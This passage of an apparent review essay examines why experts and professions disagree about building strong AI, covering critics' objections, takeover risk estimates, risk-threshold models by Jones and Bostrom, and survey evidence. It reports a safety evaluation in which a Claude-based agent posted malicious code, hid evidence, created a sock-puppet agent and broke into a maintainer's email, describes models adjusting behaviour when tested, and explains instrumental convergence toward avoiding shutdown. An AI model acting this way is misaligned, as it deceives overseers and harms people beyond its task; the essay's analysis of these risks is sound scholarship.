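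The argument from eugenics is the weakest part of the case. Bad origins do not make a project bad, and Weizenbaum had objected to the same kind of argument when McCarthy tried to discredit his book by its political associations. The goal of general machine intelligence is also older than most of the seven movements. In 1957 Simon predicted machines that could handle every problem to which people had applied their minds. Gebru and Torres also claim that builders of AGI still hold eugenicist attitudes, but a history of ideas cannot establish what a lab's staff believe. Their recommendation to build systems for defined tasks does not depend on this history.

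Torres has since put more weight on democracy. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres (2026) argues that a tiny community has enormous power over everyone's future, and that practically all of the world's 8.3 billion people do not want a superintelligence to take over. That figure is rhetorical, since nobody has polled the world's population. The majority answer in the Future of Life Institute's American poll was "not yet", and most respondents in the Chinese survey wanted Strong AI developed, though they may not want it in charge. Whatever their views, most people have had no say in the matter.

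James O'Sullivan, a scholar of digital humanities in Ireland, made a related argument in *The Politics of Superintelligence*, a 2025 essay in the magazine Noema. He thinks that talk of superintelligence strengthens the companies that build AI, even when the talk is frightening. If people believe the great danger lies in a future machine, he argues, they turn for advice to the few who claim to understand it and put off questions about bias, lost jobs and corporate responsibility. As a humanist who objects, O'Sullivan fits the expected pattern. His argument does not show that the danger is imaginary, because a company can profit from a true warning. It also does not explain *Pacing the Frontier* well, in which AI company employees say they want governments to be able to slow their own employers down.

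Some AI researchers reject the goal for reasons of method. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) recommends that researchers state specific engineering and social goals, pursue several worthwhile approaches at once, and include more disciplines and communities in choosing what to work on. Its writers, who include Margaret Mitchell, a critic of the sampling in Grace and colleagues' survey, see AGI as too vague a target to justify any particular piece of work. Dozens of definitions are in use, so two laboratories can both claim to pursue AGI while trying to build different machines, and neither has to explain whom its machine is meant to help. The paper's proposal is the clearest example of "build something else", and following it would not require a ban.

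Vague goals sometimes work well in practice, however. Claude, a general-purpose model from a frontier lab, helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A field that had funded only defined tasks might have reached that proof later or not at all. But Newport points out that the AI work on proteins that won a Nobel Prize came from a specialised system. The record so far doesn't settle which approach yields more.

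In *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue that companies invest too much in replacing workers and too little in creating new tasks for them, partly because tax systems favour machines over wages. They treat production as a collection of tasks. When a machine takes over a task, the workers who did it lose income. Workers can gain if the machine makes the economy productive enough to raise demand for other work, or if technology creates new tasks that people do better than machines. A tool that helps a nurse make decisions that once required a doctor would be the right kind of AI. A telephone system that replaces a receptionist and annoys callers saves the company a little money but adds almost nothing to what society produces.

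Acemoglu's argument applies especially to Strong AI, though he did not write it with Strong AI in mind. New tasks help workers only if people do them better or more cheaply than machines, and a machine that matches people at everything could take the new tasks as well. An economist might reply that computing power will stay scarce enough to leave people some paid work, or that governments can tax the machines' owners and share out the money. Only 37% of the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey supported a universal basic income, so even economists do not agree on how to share it.

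### Machines that might suffer

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger objects that the machines themselves might suffer. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021) he called for a worldwide ban, until 2050, on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He made an earlier version of the argument in his book *The Ego Tunnel* (2009). Evolution produced an enormous amount of suffering without anybody intending it, and he thinks engineers could do the same much faster, because a program that suffers can be copied as easily as any other.

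Metzinger proposes four conditions for suffering. The system must be conscious, have a model of itself as a single being, and have some states that are bad for it. It must also be unable to recognise its self-model as a model, so that it experiences the bad states as its own. A person in pain, for example, feels that she is hurt, not that her brain is representing damage to a body. If Metzinger is right that suffering requires all four, engineers could prevent it by making sure a machine lacks one of them. But no one yet knows how to test a machine for any of them with confidence, and Metzinger wants time to find out how.

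Estimates of when conscious machines might exist have made Metzinger's proposed ban more pressing. The median AI expert on Caviola and Saad's panel gave a 50% chance of a digital mind by 2040, ten years before the ban would end. Metzinger's argument supports a temporary ban. It would support a permanent one only if research showed that nobody can build a conscious machine without a serious risk of misery.

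The usual reply is that Strong AI might not be conscious. The man in Searle's room answers perfectly without understanding anything, and a machine could perhaps do every human job in the same way. If so, a ban on artificial consciousness would not affect most work on Strong AI. Its scope would depend on the word "knowingly". A lab that is sure its models feel nothing could continue, while one that took the possibility seriously would have to stop, so the ban would restrict the most scrupulous labs most. Others point out that conscious machines might enjoy their lives, and that a ban would prevent those lives too. Metzinger gives suffering much more weight than pleasure, and people who do not share that priority have less reason to accept his conclusion.

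### The case for building it

The most popular argument in favour of developing Strong AI is medical. In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that powerful AI could bring about 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years. He reasons that much of the progress in biology comes from a few discoveries, often new methods for measuring or altering cells, and that a very large number of AI systems working as brilliant, tireless researchers would make such discoveries more often. Because cells take time to grow and patients take time to recover, he expects progress to become roughly ten times faster, not a thousand. If he is right, people will die during each year of delay whom earlier medical advances would have saved.

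The argument about science is similar, and developments in mathematics in 2026 have made it much more credible. The argument about abundance is that machines that can do all work could make everyone rich.

Some people who fear superintelligence still want it built eventually. Torres quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who wants scientists to have time to make it safe but thinks a permanent ban would condemn humanity to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Torres disagrees, answering that most people have no wish to become digital beings or settle other galaxies, and would not miss either.

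Newport and Weizenbaum, both discussed above, also offer replies to the case for building Strong AI. Newport's examples suggest that specialised systems, such as better protein models, could deliver many of the medical benefits without it. Two months before his death in 2008, Weizenbaum said on a Davos panel with founders of internet companies that the world already had abundance and that the powerful refused to share it, according to The New Republic. Similarly, the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected the richest tenth to hold most of the wealth even if very capable AI sped up growth.

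Neither reply is conclusive. Nobody has managed to turn many medical problems, such as why people age, into defined tasks, and solving them might take an AI that can do general research. A poor country with no machines would also have nothing extra to share. So supporters and opponents who agree that cures are good and inequality is bad may still disagree about whether the cures require Strong AI and who would receive them.

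Williams's argument concerns people who leave this debate because they consider superintelligence a fantasy. He describes three linked beliefs: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly lead to superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world shortly afterwards. Williams is a sceptic himself. He holds that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and he doubts the speed and scale of all three developments, but he knows of no decisive argument against them. He thinks the believers are right about the direction of change, and that the best sceptical arguments show only that it may be slower and more uneven than they expect.

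He supports this partly with the record of past forecasts. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. By contrast, forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for the following five years has held up well. One question and one scenario are a small sample, and people remember bold predictions better when they come true. But these examples are still a reason to distrust anyone who confidently says that superintelligence will not happen.

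Williams concludes that sceptics must allow that the believers might be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions. He does not conclude that anyone should build superintelligence. His argument supports Weizenbaum, Acemoglu and Metzinger more than the labs, because their objections only matter if the machines can be built. Newport's position is more awkward, because he thinks governments should step in but has told them that the machine that would worry them most is a fairy tale.

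## Why people who accept the risk still disagree about building

Weizenbaum, Acemoglu and Metzinger could object to Strong AI even if people kept full control of it. Many AI researchers fear that people would lose control, and some scholars in other fields share that fear. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, for example, joined computer scientists in writing *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023).

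Some people who take this danger seriously disagree about building Strong AI because they differ on how likely a catastrophe is and how soon it could happen. Others agree on the odds but not on how much risk is acceptable.

### How people could lose control

The usual argument has three steps:

1. Training does not reliably give an AI system the goals its developers intend.
2. Once a system is much more capable than its developers, they can no longer check whether it is doing what they wanted.
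3. Recursive self-improvement could produce such systems so quickly that developers have no time to correct their goals or find better ways to check them.

Developers train today's models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, criticised it in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Shivaune Field, 2026) reports their argument that the method rewards a model for scoring well, which is different from making it want to help.

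Christiano's example came from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. While working on a challenge, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the person who maintained the code got in its way, the agent hid the evidence, created a second agent that posed as a user to support its request, and broke into the maintainer's email. Because the agent was still working on its assigned task, the incident is better evidence that training had not ruled out lying and hacking than that AI systems want power for themselves.

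Dario Amodei accepts that AI is dangerous but distrusts predictions of disaster based on general arguments about goals. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström quotes Amodei as writing that years of working with AI have left him "somewhat skeptical of this overly theoretical mode of thinking". Häggström replies that if this experience gives reason to expect a good outcome, Amodei should explain that reason. A system that surprises its makers could turn out better or worse than they expected, so unpredictability alone is not reassuring.

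Hinton compares people supervising a far more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult. The comparison is imperfect because developers train the system and can watch thousands of copies of it at work. Checking an answer can also be easier than producing it, as with formal proofs, but most decisions can't be checked that way. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano's claim that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and adjust to what they think the tester wants. If so, a model's good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

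The main new evidence about speed is METR's finding that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR also says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot properly check the conclusion.

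A doubling of speed does not by itself lead to an intelligence explosion. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Suppose one year's worth of progress takes a year, the next takes six months, the next three months, and so on. Unlimited progress would then fit into two years. Something must eventually slow such a process, and researchers disagree about whether that would happen before or after AI surpasses people. The philosopher Toby Ord, interviewed in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), thinks self-improvement is uniquely dangerous but might not work at all.

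Small disagreements about each step can lead to a large disagreement about the conclusion. Someone who gives each of the three steps an 80% chance, assuming the previous ones hold, puts the chance of all three at about 51%. At 40% each, the chance is about 6%. The argument could also hold without the third step, since people could lose control slowly, but they would then have more time to notice and respond.

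### How likely and how soon

Christiano is among the most worried specialists. He heads the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he says he speaks as a private citizen. In his first Toronto lecture, quoted at length in *Driverless* (Wells 2026), he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems would run the world and that people who wanted to stop them could no more do so than an ordinary person could stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

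He gave figures for a shorter period in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He thought the risk of a takeover within a year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if companies took no precautions that slowed them down. He put the chance of superintelligence arriving within that year at about one in three on the current path. If a takeover requires superintelligence, his figures for development at full speed imply at least a three-in-ten risk that people would lose control once it existed.

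Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects slower progress than the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo does. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil doubts that AI systems could keep making themselves much better with a fixed supply of computing power and little new data. He gives such runaway improvement a 10–20% chance over the next three years, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo puts the chance of runaway improvement above 50%.

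Erdil's figure is for very capable AI and Christiano's is for a takeover, so they are not directly comparable. But if Erdil thought people would have a 30% chance of losing control, his figures would imply a risk of 3–6% over three years from this kind of explosion, far below 50%. Expectations about speed explain only part of the difference, since even if superintelligence were certain to arrive, a 30% chance of losing control would mean a risk of 30%, still below 50%. Erdil might put the risk lower still, since he and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how well future AI systems would treat people.

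The three men all work on AI or study its progress for a living, so their disagreement is not between engineers and humanists. They also disagree about what to do. Christiano wants the labs to stop improving their training algorithms now, at least until they can protect those algorithms from theft, while Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. But Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that society needs a serious plan even if the lower odds are right.

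### The same estimate, opposite verdicts

Suppose two people agree that building Strong AI has a chance p of causing a catastrophe. If it goes well, the world gains a benefit B compared with never building it. If it goes badly, the world suffers a loss L. On average, building is better than never building when

(1 − p)B > pL

which is the same as

p < B / (B + L).

The highest risk worth taking is B/(B + L), where B is how good success would be and L is how bad a catastrophe would be. Someone who thinks the catastrophe would be nine times as bad as success would be good (B = 1, L = 9) should accept a risk of up to 10%. Someone who thinks it would be 99 times as bad (L = 99) should accept only 1%. If they agree on every fact about the technology and both put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, the first should build it and the second should not.

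The highest risk a person would accept also depends on how much benefit they expect. If the first person expected half as much benefit from Strong AI, that limit would fall from 10% to about 5%. Someone can therefore be more opposed to building it than an AI researcher is without thinking it is riskier. The formula also shows how so many respondents in the Chinese survey could expect existential risks and still want Strong AI developed without contradicting themselves.

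"Never" is rarely the only alternative to "now". Suppose a delay for safety research would cut the risk from 10% to 5%. With B = 1 and L = 9, building now is worth 0.90 − 0.90 = 0, no better than never building. If the delay costs a share c of the benefit, for instance because people die of diseases that AI would have cured, building later is worth

0.95(1 − c) − 0.45.

This is positive as long as c is below about 53%, so this person should wait even if the delay loses half the benefit. The person with L = 99 should keep waiting until the risk is below 1%. The two could support the same pause for a while, though one wants to build when it ends and the other may never want to.

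Waiting only helps if people use the time well. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its computing power between making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. In the model, some danger comes from each increase in capability, however slowly it happens, and some builds up every month that a powerful system is in use. Slowing down can add to the second kind.

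In Gan's main scenario, full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, especially early on, cuts that to 51% without delaying any advance in capability. In a milder scenario, the same change cuts the risk from 25% to 14%. The 75% and 25% starting figures are assumptions, not forecasts. Even a large improvement in safety may be too small, since 14% is still above the threshold for both people in the example.

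### An economist's model of growth and extinction

The values of B and L in these examples are arbitrary. In *The AI Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2024) tried to derive them from the way economists usually value income and human life. He asks when society should continue with AI that speeds up growth but might cause extinction. The figures below are from the 2023 working-paper version.

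In Jones's simpler model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. The expected loss from another year of AI is therefore equivalent to 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so the risk is worth taking. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption, and they should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption. If the risk is 2% a year, the expected loss is 12% from the start, so they should never use it.

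How long they should continue depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called gamma (γ). When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being can never rise above a fixed limit. If the AI carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, people with γ = 1 should use it for 40 years. They would become 55 times richer if they survived, but would face a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk.

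In Jones's second model, adopting AI carries a one-time risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live to 100 on average. The table gives the highest risk worth taking for different benefits.

| Value of γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and lives of 200 years | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and lives of 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
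| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because people who already have plenty gain little from more. Longer lives would justify a much larger risk, because dying of disease and dying in a catastrophe are losses of the same kind. If Jones is right, Amodei's medical argument for Strong AI is much stronger than the argument that it would make everyone rich.

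Jones calls the yearly risks in the simpler model "completely made up" and presents both models as ways to see which assumptions matter. He treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population, although many people think extinction is worse. He also leaves out safety research and notes that it may be best to wait until the risk has fallen as far as it can. Houlden (2024) extends the model to include pauses, and in a corrected version of the code, some pause is best in certain cases.

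### Whose lives count and who decides

Bostrom, an early and influential writer on existential risk from AI, now argues that even a high risk can be worth taking. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people alive today. He assumes that they have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligence could keep them as healthy as 20-year-olds, with a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Building it then increases their expected years of life when

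(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

or whenever the chance that everyone dies is below about 97%. In the earlier formula, L is the 40 years they would lose and B is the 1,360 they would gain.

The result depends mainly on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. The acceptable risk also varies greatly with age. For 20 more years, someone with five years left could accept an 80% risk, while a child with 80 years left should accept at most 20%. No single threshold suits everybody, and the older person can't take the gamble without the child taking it too. Jones points out that poor people might also accept risks that rich people would refuse, because they have more to gain from growth.

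Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation now or wait for a safer one. In most of his cases the best delay is no more than a few years, because about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. Waiting is less worthwhile if safety improves very slowly, because people keep dying in the meantime. Under many assumptions, he recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it.

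Häggström objects that Bostrom does not discuss consent. He thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he proposes that builders should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. A majority could still impose a deadly risk on a minority, but that would be more defensible than letting a few companies decide. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* argues that a few percent of risk can be a rational gamble for humanity, but that people who care only about their own survival should accept even more risk. Safer techniques may therefore simply encourage them to go ahead sooner.

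Bostrom also leaves out people who have not been born, as he openly says. According to a note accompanying an online version of the paper, an overall judgement would have to include other important factors. Häggström cares about future generations and thinks many others do too. If extinction also means the loss of everyone who might have lived later, L becomes much larger and the acceptable risk much smaller.

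Jones found that giving the future more weight can either lower or raise the highest acceptable risk, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. In his infinite-consumption case with γ = 2, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not lengthen lives. If AI doubles life expectancy, it raises the acceptable risk from 30.4% to 91.2%, because every later generation would also live longer. This increase depends on adding up well-being across everyone who ever lives. Someone who thinks that humanity should continue, however long each life is, has no reason to accept it.

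### If a rival would build it anyway

Some people who think Strong AI is too dangerous still want their own company or country to build it, because a less careful rival might do so first. The same formula can show when this reasoning works. For the person with L = 99 and p = 5%, building is worth 0.95 − 4.95 = −4, so she would rather nobody built it. If a careless rival would have an 8% chance of causing a catastrophe, the rival's project is worth 0.92 − 7.92 = −7 to her. She should then build first if the chance of the rival building is above four in seven, or about 57%.

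This calculation assumes that building first stops the rival. If both build, and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe rises to about 12.6%, higher than if the rival built alone. If the rival is as careful as she is, building first does not reduce the danger. Her decision may also affect the rival's. Two companies that each build only because they expect the other to could both prefer an agreement to stop.

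The argument therefore depends heavily on whether such an agreement is possible. Ord thinks a ban on superintelligence and a treaty between the United States and China are both possible. Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty will be needed. Someone who considers a treaty hopeless has more reason to build, but less chance of slowing down safely later. A treaty would need a way to check compliance, a problem that also troubled several of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed.

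Christiano takes the threat from rivals seriously but disagrees with those who want to race. He argues that a lab with poor security cannot keep its lead, because an adversary could steal its models or methods and continue if the lab slowed down. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, with enough access to extract most of their work on algorithms. He thinks fixing this would take months, possibly six to twelve. Until then, a lab that improves its algorithms to stay ahead of a rival may also be helping that rival, which could steal the improvements.

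## Why the professions might differ

People can disagree about the chance of a catastrophe, or about how much risk is acceptable, without dividing by profession. If AI researchers favour Strong AI more than humanities scholars do, people with different views may enter different professions, the professions may change people's views, or the two groups may differ in something else that affects opinion, such as the share of men. All three can happen at once. The difference may also be smaller than the 14-point gap in the Chinese survey suggests, since only 55 humanities and social science scholars took part.

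### Who goes into AI

Someone who thinks AI is dangerous or useless is unlikely to spend years learning to build it. If people who approve of Strong AI are more likely to enter the field, AI researchers will view it more favourably than outsiders do, even if nothing they learn there changes their minds.

A weak tendency of this kind is enough. Suppose that 64% of students in every subject approve of Strong AI, the same share as among the Chinese humanities and social science scholars, and that those who approve are twice as likely as the rest to become AI researchers. The share of AI researchers who approve is then

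(0.64 × 2) / (0.64 × 2 + 0.36) ≈ 78%

which reproduces the 14-point gap.

If selection is at work, few AI researchers should want the field to give up its most ambitious goal. Severin Field asked 111 AI experts about this for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, one of the few surveys that let researchers answer "never". Only 7% thought we should never build AGI. Another 42% chose "eventually, but not soon", 28% wanted it soon but not as fast as possible, and 23% wanted to develop more powerful and general systems as fast as possible. Even among the ten or so AI safety researchers, three-quarters chose "eventually, but not soon".

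These answers fit the explanation, but Field did not ask anyone outside AI, so they can't show that outsiders say "never" more often. A survey of first-year students would be a better test, because if selection explains the gap, future engineers and historians should disagree before either group has learned much.

A study at Harvard shows how much a self-selected group can differ from AI researchers in general. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to hear Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares 2026) reports the answers of the 89 people who completed a survey both before and after. Before the talk, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad was about 50%, compared with 5% among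 AI researchers in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey.

The two questions differed slightly. The Harvard audience had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and chose from ranges instead of writing a number. They also answered more than two years later, when AI was far more capable. A fairer comparison is possible because several pollsters have asked, in the same words, whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed, compared with 70% of American voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Opinion at Harvard may have shifted in two years, but probably not enough to explain the 53-point gap.

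Kestin and Soares found no significant difference between the 25 audience members who belonged to a university and the 64 who did not. Choosing to attend apparently mattered more than where people worked. Self-selection is also a problem for any survey that recruits philosophers or engineers at events about the dangers of AI, as Müller and Bostrom did at conferences on its future.

### Careers and pay

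A researcher whose salary, grants or shares depend on progress in AI has a reason to think well of it. If this affects opinions, researchers in companies should view AI more favourably than academics with similar training do, and should be least critical of whatever their employers profit from.

The UCL survey offers a good test, because AI companies save a lot of money by training models on other people's text and images without asking. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 43% of researchers in industry thought companies should need the creator's explicit permission, compared with 47% of academics, not a significant difference. According to Tech Brew, 25% of those in industry would let companies train on anything publicly available, compared with 20% of the British public. But a quarter of the public answered "don't know", and among people with an opinion the shares were about equal.

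Other answers from the same survey are mixed. Researchers in companies were more likely than academics to name job losses (9% against 7%) or hype (7% against 4%) as their main worry, although both reflect badly on their employers. But almost none named damage to the environment, compared with 2% of academics. In Field's survey, 36% of industry respondents wanted development as fast as possible, compared with 23% of academics, though only 18 people from industry took part.

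Stronger evidence comes from a 1990 survey of scientists in Colorado and New Mexico about the risks of nuclear waste, which both states had fought over for years. Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues wrote to 1,513 members of a large scientific association, and 1,011 replied (*Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, 1991). That 67% response rate makes selection bias a much smaller concern than in surveys of AI researchers, where usually 10% or fewer of the people invited answer.

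Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and scientific expertise*, found that scientists at universities or in state and local government saw greater risks in nuclear energy and waste than those who worked for federal organisations or private research laboratories, or as business consultants, whatever their field. This is consistent with careers shaping opinions, but a chemist who fears radiation may also turn down a job at a nuclear laboratory. Separating the two explanations would require following the same people as they changed jobs.

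Scientists' views also differed by discipline. Life scientists saw greater risks than physicists, chemists and engineers did, and they strongly opposed imposing risks on people who had not consented. Two scientists may therefore agree about how often a waste container will leak but disagree about whether anyone may put it near a town that has refused it. Häggström also objects to Bostrom's case for building superintelligence on the grounds of consent.

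Overall, about 25% of the scientists thought that permanent storage posed "extreme" or "a lot of" risk, compared with 56% of the public and 69% of members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group. Scientific knowledge may not explain the difference, since only 27% of state legislators saw that much risk, and presumably few of them were physicists.

Humanities scholars also have careers to protect. A translator who teaches at a university may lose both commissions and students to AI, so self-interest could widen the gap between the professions by making scholars like her more opposed to strong AI, even if it had no effect on engineers' views.

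### Distance from the work

The sociologist Harry Collins spent decades among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* (2015), he explains a pattern he calls "distance lends enchantment". People who do an experiment know how many judgements and near-failures went into it. The further someone is from the work, the more clearly right or wrong the result looks, so outsiders can be more certain than insiders.

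The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles. His paper *The Certainty Trough* (1998) argues that doubt about a technology is lowest at a middle distance from it, among people who are committed to it but only use it, such as managers who rely on engineers' reports. The people who build and test a system have more doubts because they know its weaknesses. Doubt is also higher among outsiders who distrust the institutions behind the technology or prefer a different technology. On this account, trust does not simply increase with closeness to a technology, as one might expect.

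O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that their survey supports "distance lends enchantment" in AI and that the researchers closest to the technology are more uncertain about it. Their evidence is mainly that researchers' opinions vary widely, but researchers can disagree even when each of them is certain. O'Donovan and colleagues also asked respondents how far their jobs involved AI (75% answered "mostly"), which could have provided a test, but they do not compare the answers of people closer to the work with those of people further away.

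O'Donovan and colleagues also report results that count against the idea. If distance makes people more certain, the public should take one-sided views of AI more often than AI scientists do. In the comparison by Bao, Calice and Brossard, 30.1% of the scientists and 29.7% of the public held one-sided views, either positive or sceptical, although the public leaned much more towards scepticism.

Collins's pattern also cannot explain why humanities scholars would approve less, because distance can make a technology look perfect as easily as it can make it look hopeless. MacKenzie's pattern is more useful here because it suggests that engineers and humanities scholars might both have doubts, and that executives and investors who have staked money on systems they don't build would have the fewest. A survey that compared only engineers with humanities scholars would miss those executives and investors.

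Closeness to a technology does not always bring good judgement about it. Myanna Lahsen, who observed and interviewed climate modellers, found that they were sometimes less able than some users to identify their models' shortcomings, though so many people contributed to each model that it was hard to separate makers from users. Similarly, a historian who asks a chatbot about the period she studies may notice mistakes that nobody at the company that made it would recognise.

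People's views of a technology may depend more on what they look for in their work than on how closely they work with it. For example, *Scientists versus Regulators* found that scientists and engineers who developed nanotechnology, which involves engineering materials at the scale of molecules, saw significantly less risk in it than people who assessed or regulated its safety. Specialists in its health and environmental effects did not differ significantly from the regulators. The groups also disagreed about how new the risks were, how much precaution they called for, and whether markets and voluntary rules could manage them.

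Developers of a technology could worry less about it than their colleagues do, even if experts in general don't worry less than the public. *Expert Views on Regulatory Preparedness for Managing the Risks of Nanotechnologies* cites an early study in which nanotechnology experts worried more than laypeople did, and evidence that people who develop the materials are more optimistic than those who study or manage the risks. Workplace habits may be part of the reason. For *Scientists’ Understandings of Risk of Nanomaterials*, researchers observed laboratories in the United States and Sweden to see how scientists' ideas of risk and their daily routines affect each other.

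Some AI researchers work on making models more capable, while safety and ethics researchers look for failures and harms. Sociologists who write about AI usually look for failures and harms too, which may make them more worried than engineers.

### Familiarity with particular arguments

A researcher can know a great deal about AI without knowing the arguments that it might escape human control. To test this, Field used the concept of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals. A system told to cure a disease and one told to win at chess would both fail if someone switched them off, and both would do better with more computing power. Each therefore has a reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources, even though nobody gave it either aim.

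Only 21% of Field's respondents knew this idea well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The paper's abstract mistakenly says that 21% "had heard of" it.) By contrast, nearly all respondents knew about logistic regression, a basic statistical method. Safety researchers knew the safety terms much better but were less familiar with some harder machine learning ideas.

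Field also found that people who expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own were more likely to believe that we can always turn it off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. They also tended to want AGI sooner. Other respondents thought of advanced AI as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself, and wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe.

Field describes these as two worldviews, but many people combined them. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% thought such risks are generally overstated. At least 20% must have agreed with both.

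Respondents who knew the safety literature were less likely to see AI as a controllable tool. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than people, 15% thought we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. The relationships were weak overall. The strongest correlation Field reports between familiarity with a safety term and one of these beliefs is −0.30, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. At that strength, familiarity would account for about 9% of the variation in people's answers.

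Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, but familiarity and worry could also be correlated because people who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had taken part in the same fellowship on AI risk. The safety researchers knew the terms best and worried most, so a group of about ten people could account for much of the correlation.

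Field tried to change people's minds by randomly giving each respondent one of four short texts. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. The warnings had no clear effect. But only 87 people got past this part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so Field could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The Harvard talk had more influence. Among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the arguments, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares also found that, before the talk, people who knew the arguments well did not have significantly higher estimates than the others. The newcomers may have learned something important or given the answer they thought was expected, and nobody asked them again a month later.

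Familiarity with these arguments does not explain the gap between the professions well. Literary scholars are less likely than AI researchers to have heard of instrumental convergence, so if ignorance of it made people complacent, literary scholars should be more complacent than AI researchers. They may have read other arguments, about work, power or how machines affect people's sense of themselves, but Field did not ask about those.

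### Separate literatures

People who read different journals and write with different colleagues can disagree for years without encountering each other's best arguments. The best-documented case is the split between AI safety and AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller describe two complaints that keep the fields apart. Ethics researchers object that concern about distant catastrophes takes money and attention from people whom AI already harms, while engineers object that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague to use when building a system.

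The two groups also understand failure differently. When an AI system does harm, a safety researcher tends to look for a badly specified goal, and an ethics researcher tends to look for an injustice the system has absorbed from its data or the institution using it. If a bank's model leads it to refuse loans to people from poor districts, a safety researcher might try to correct what the model optimises, while an ethics researcher might ask why the bank gets to decide who can borrow.

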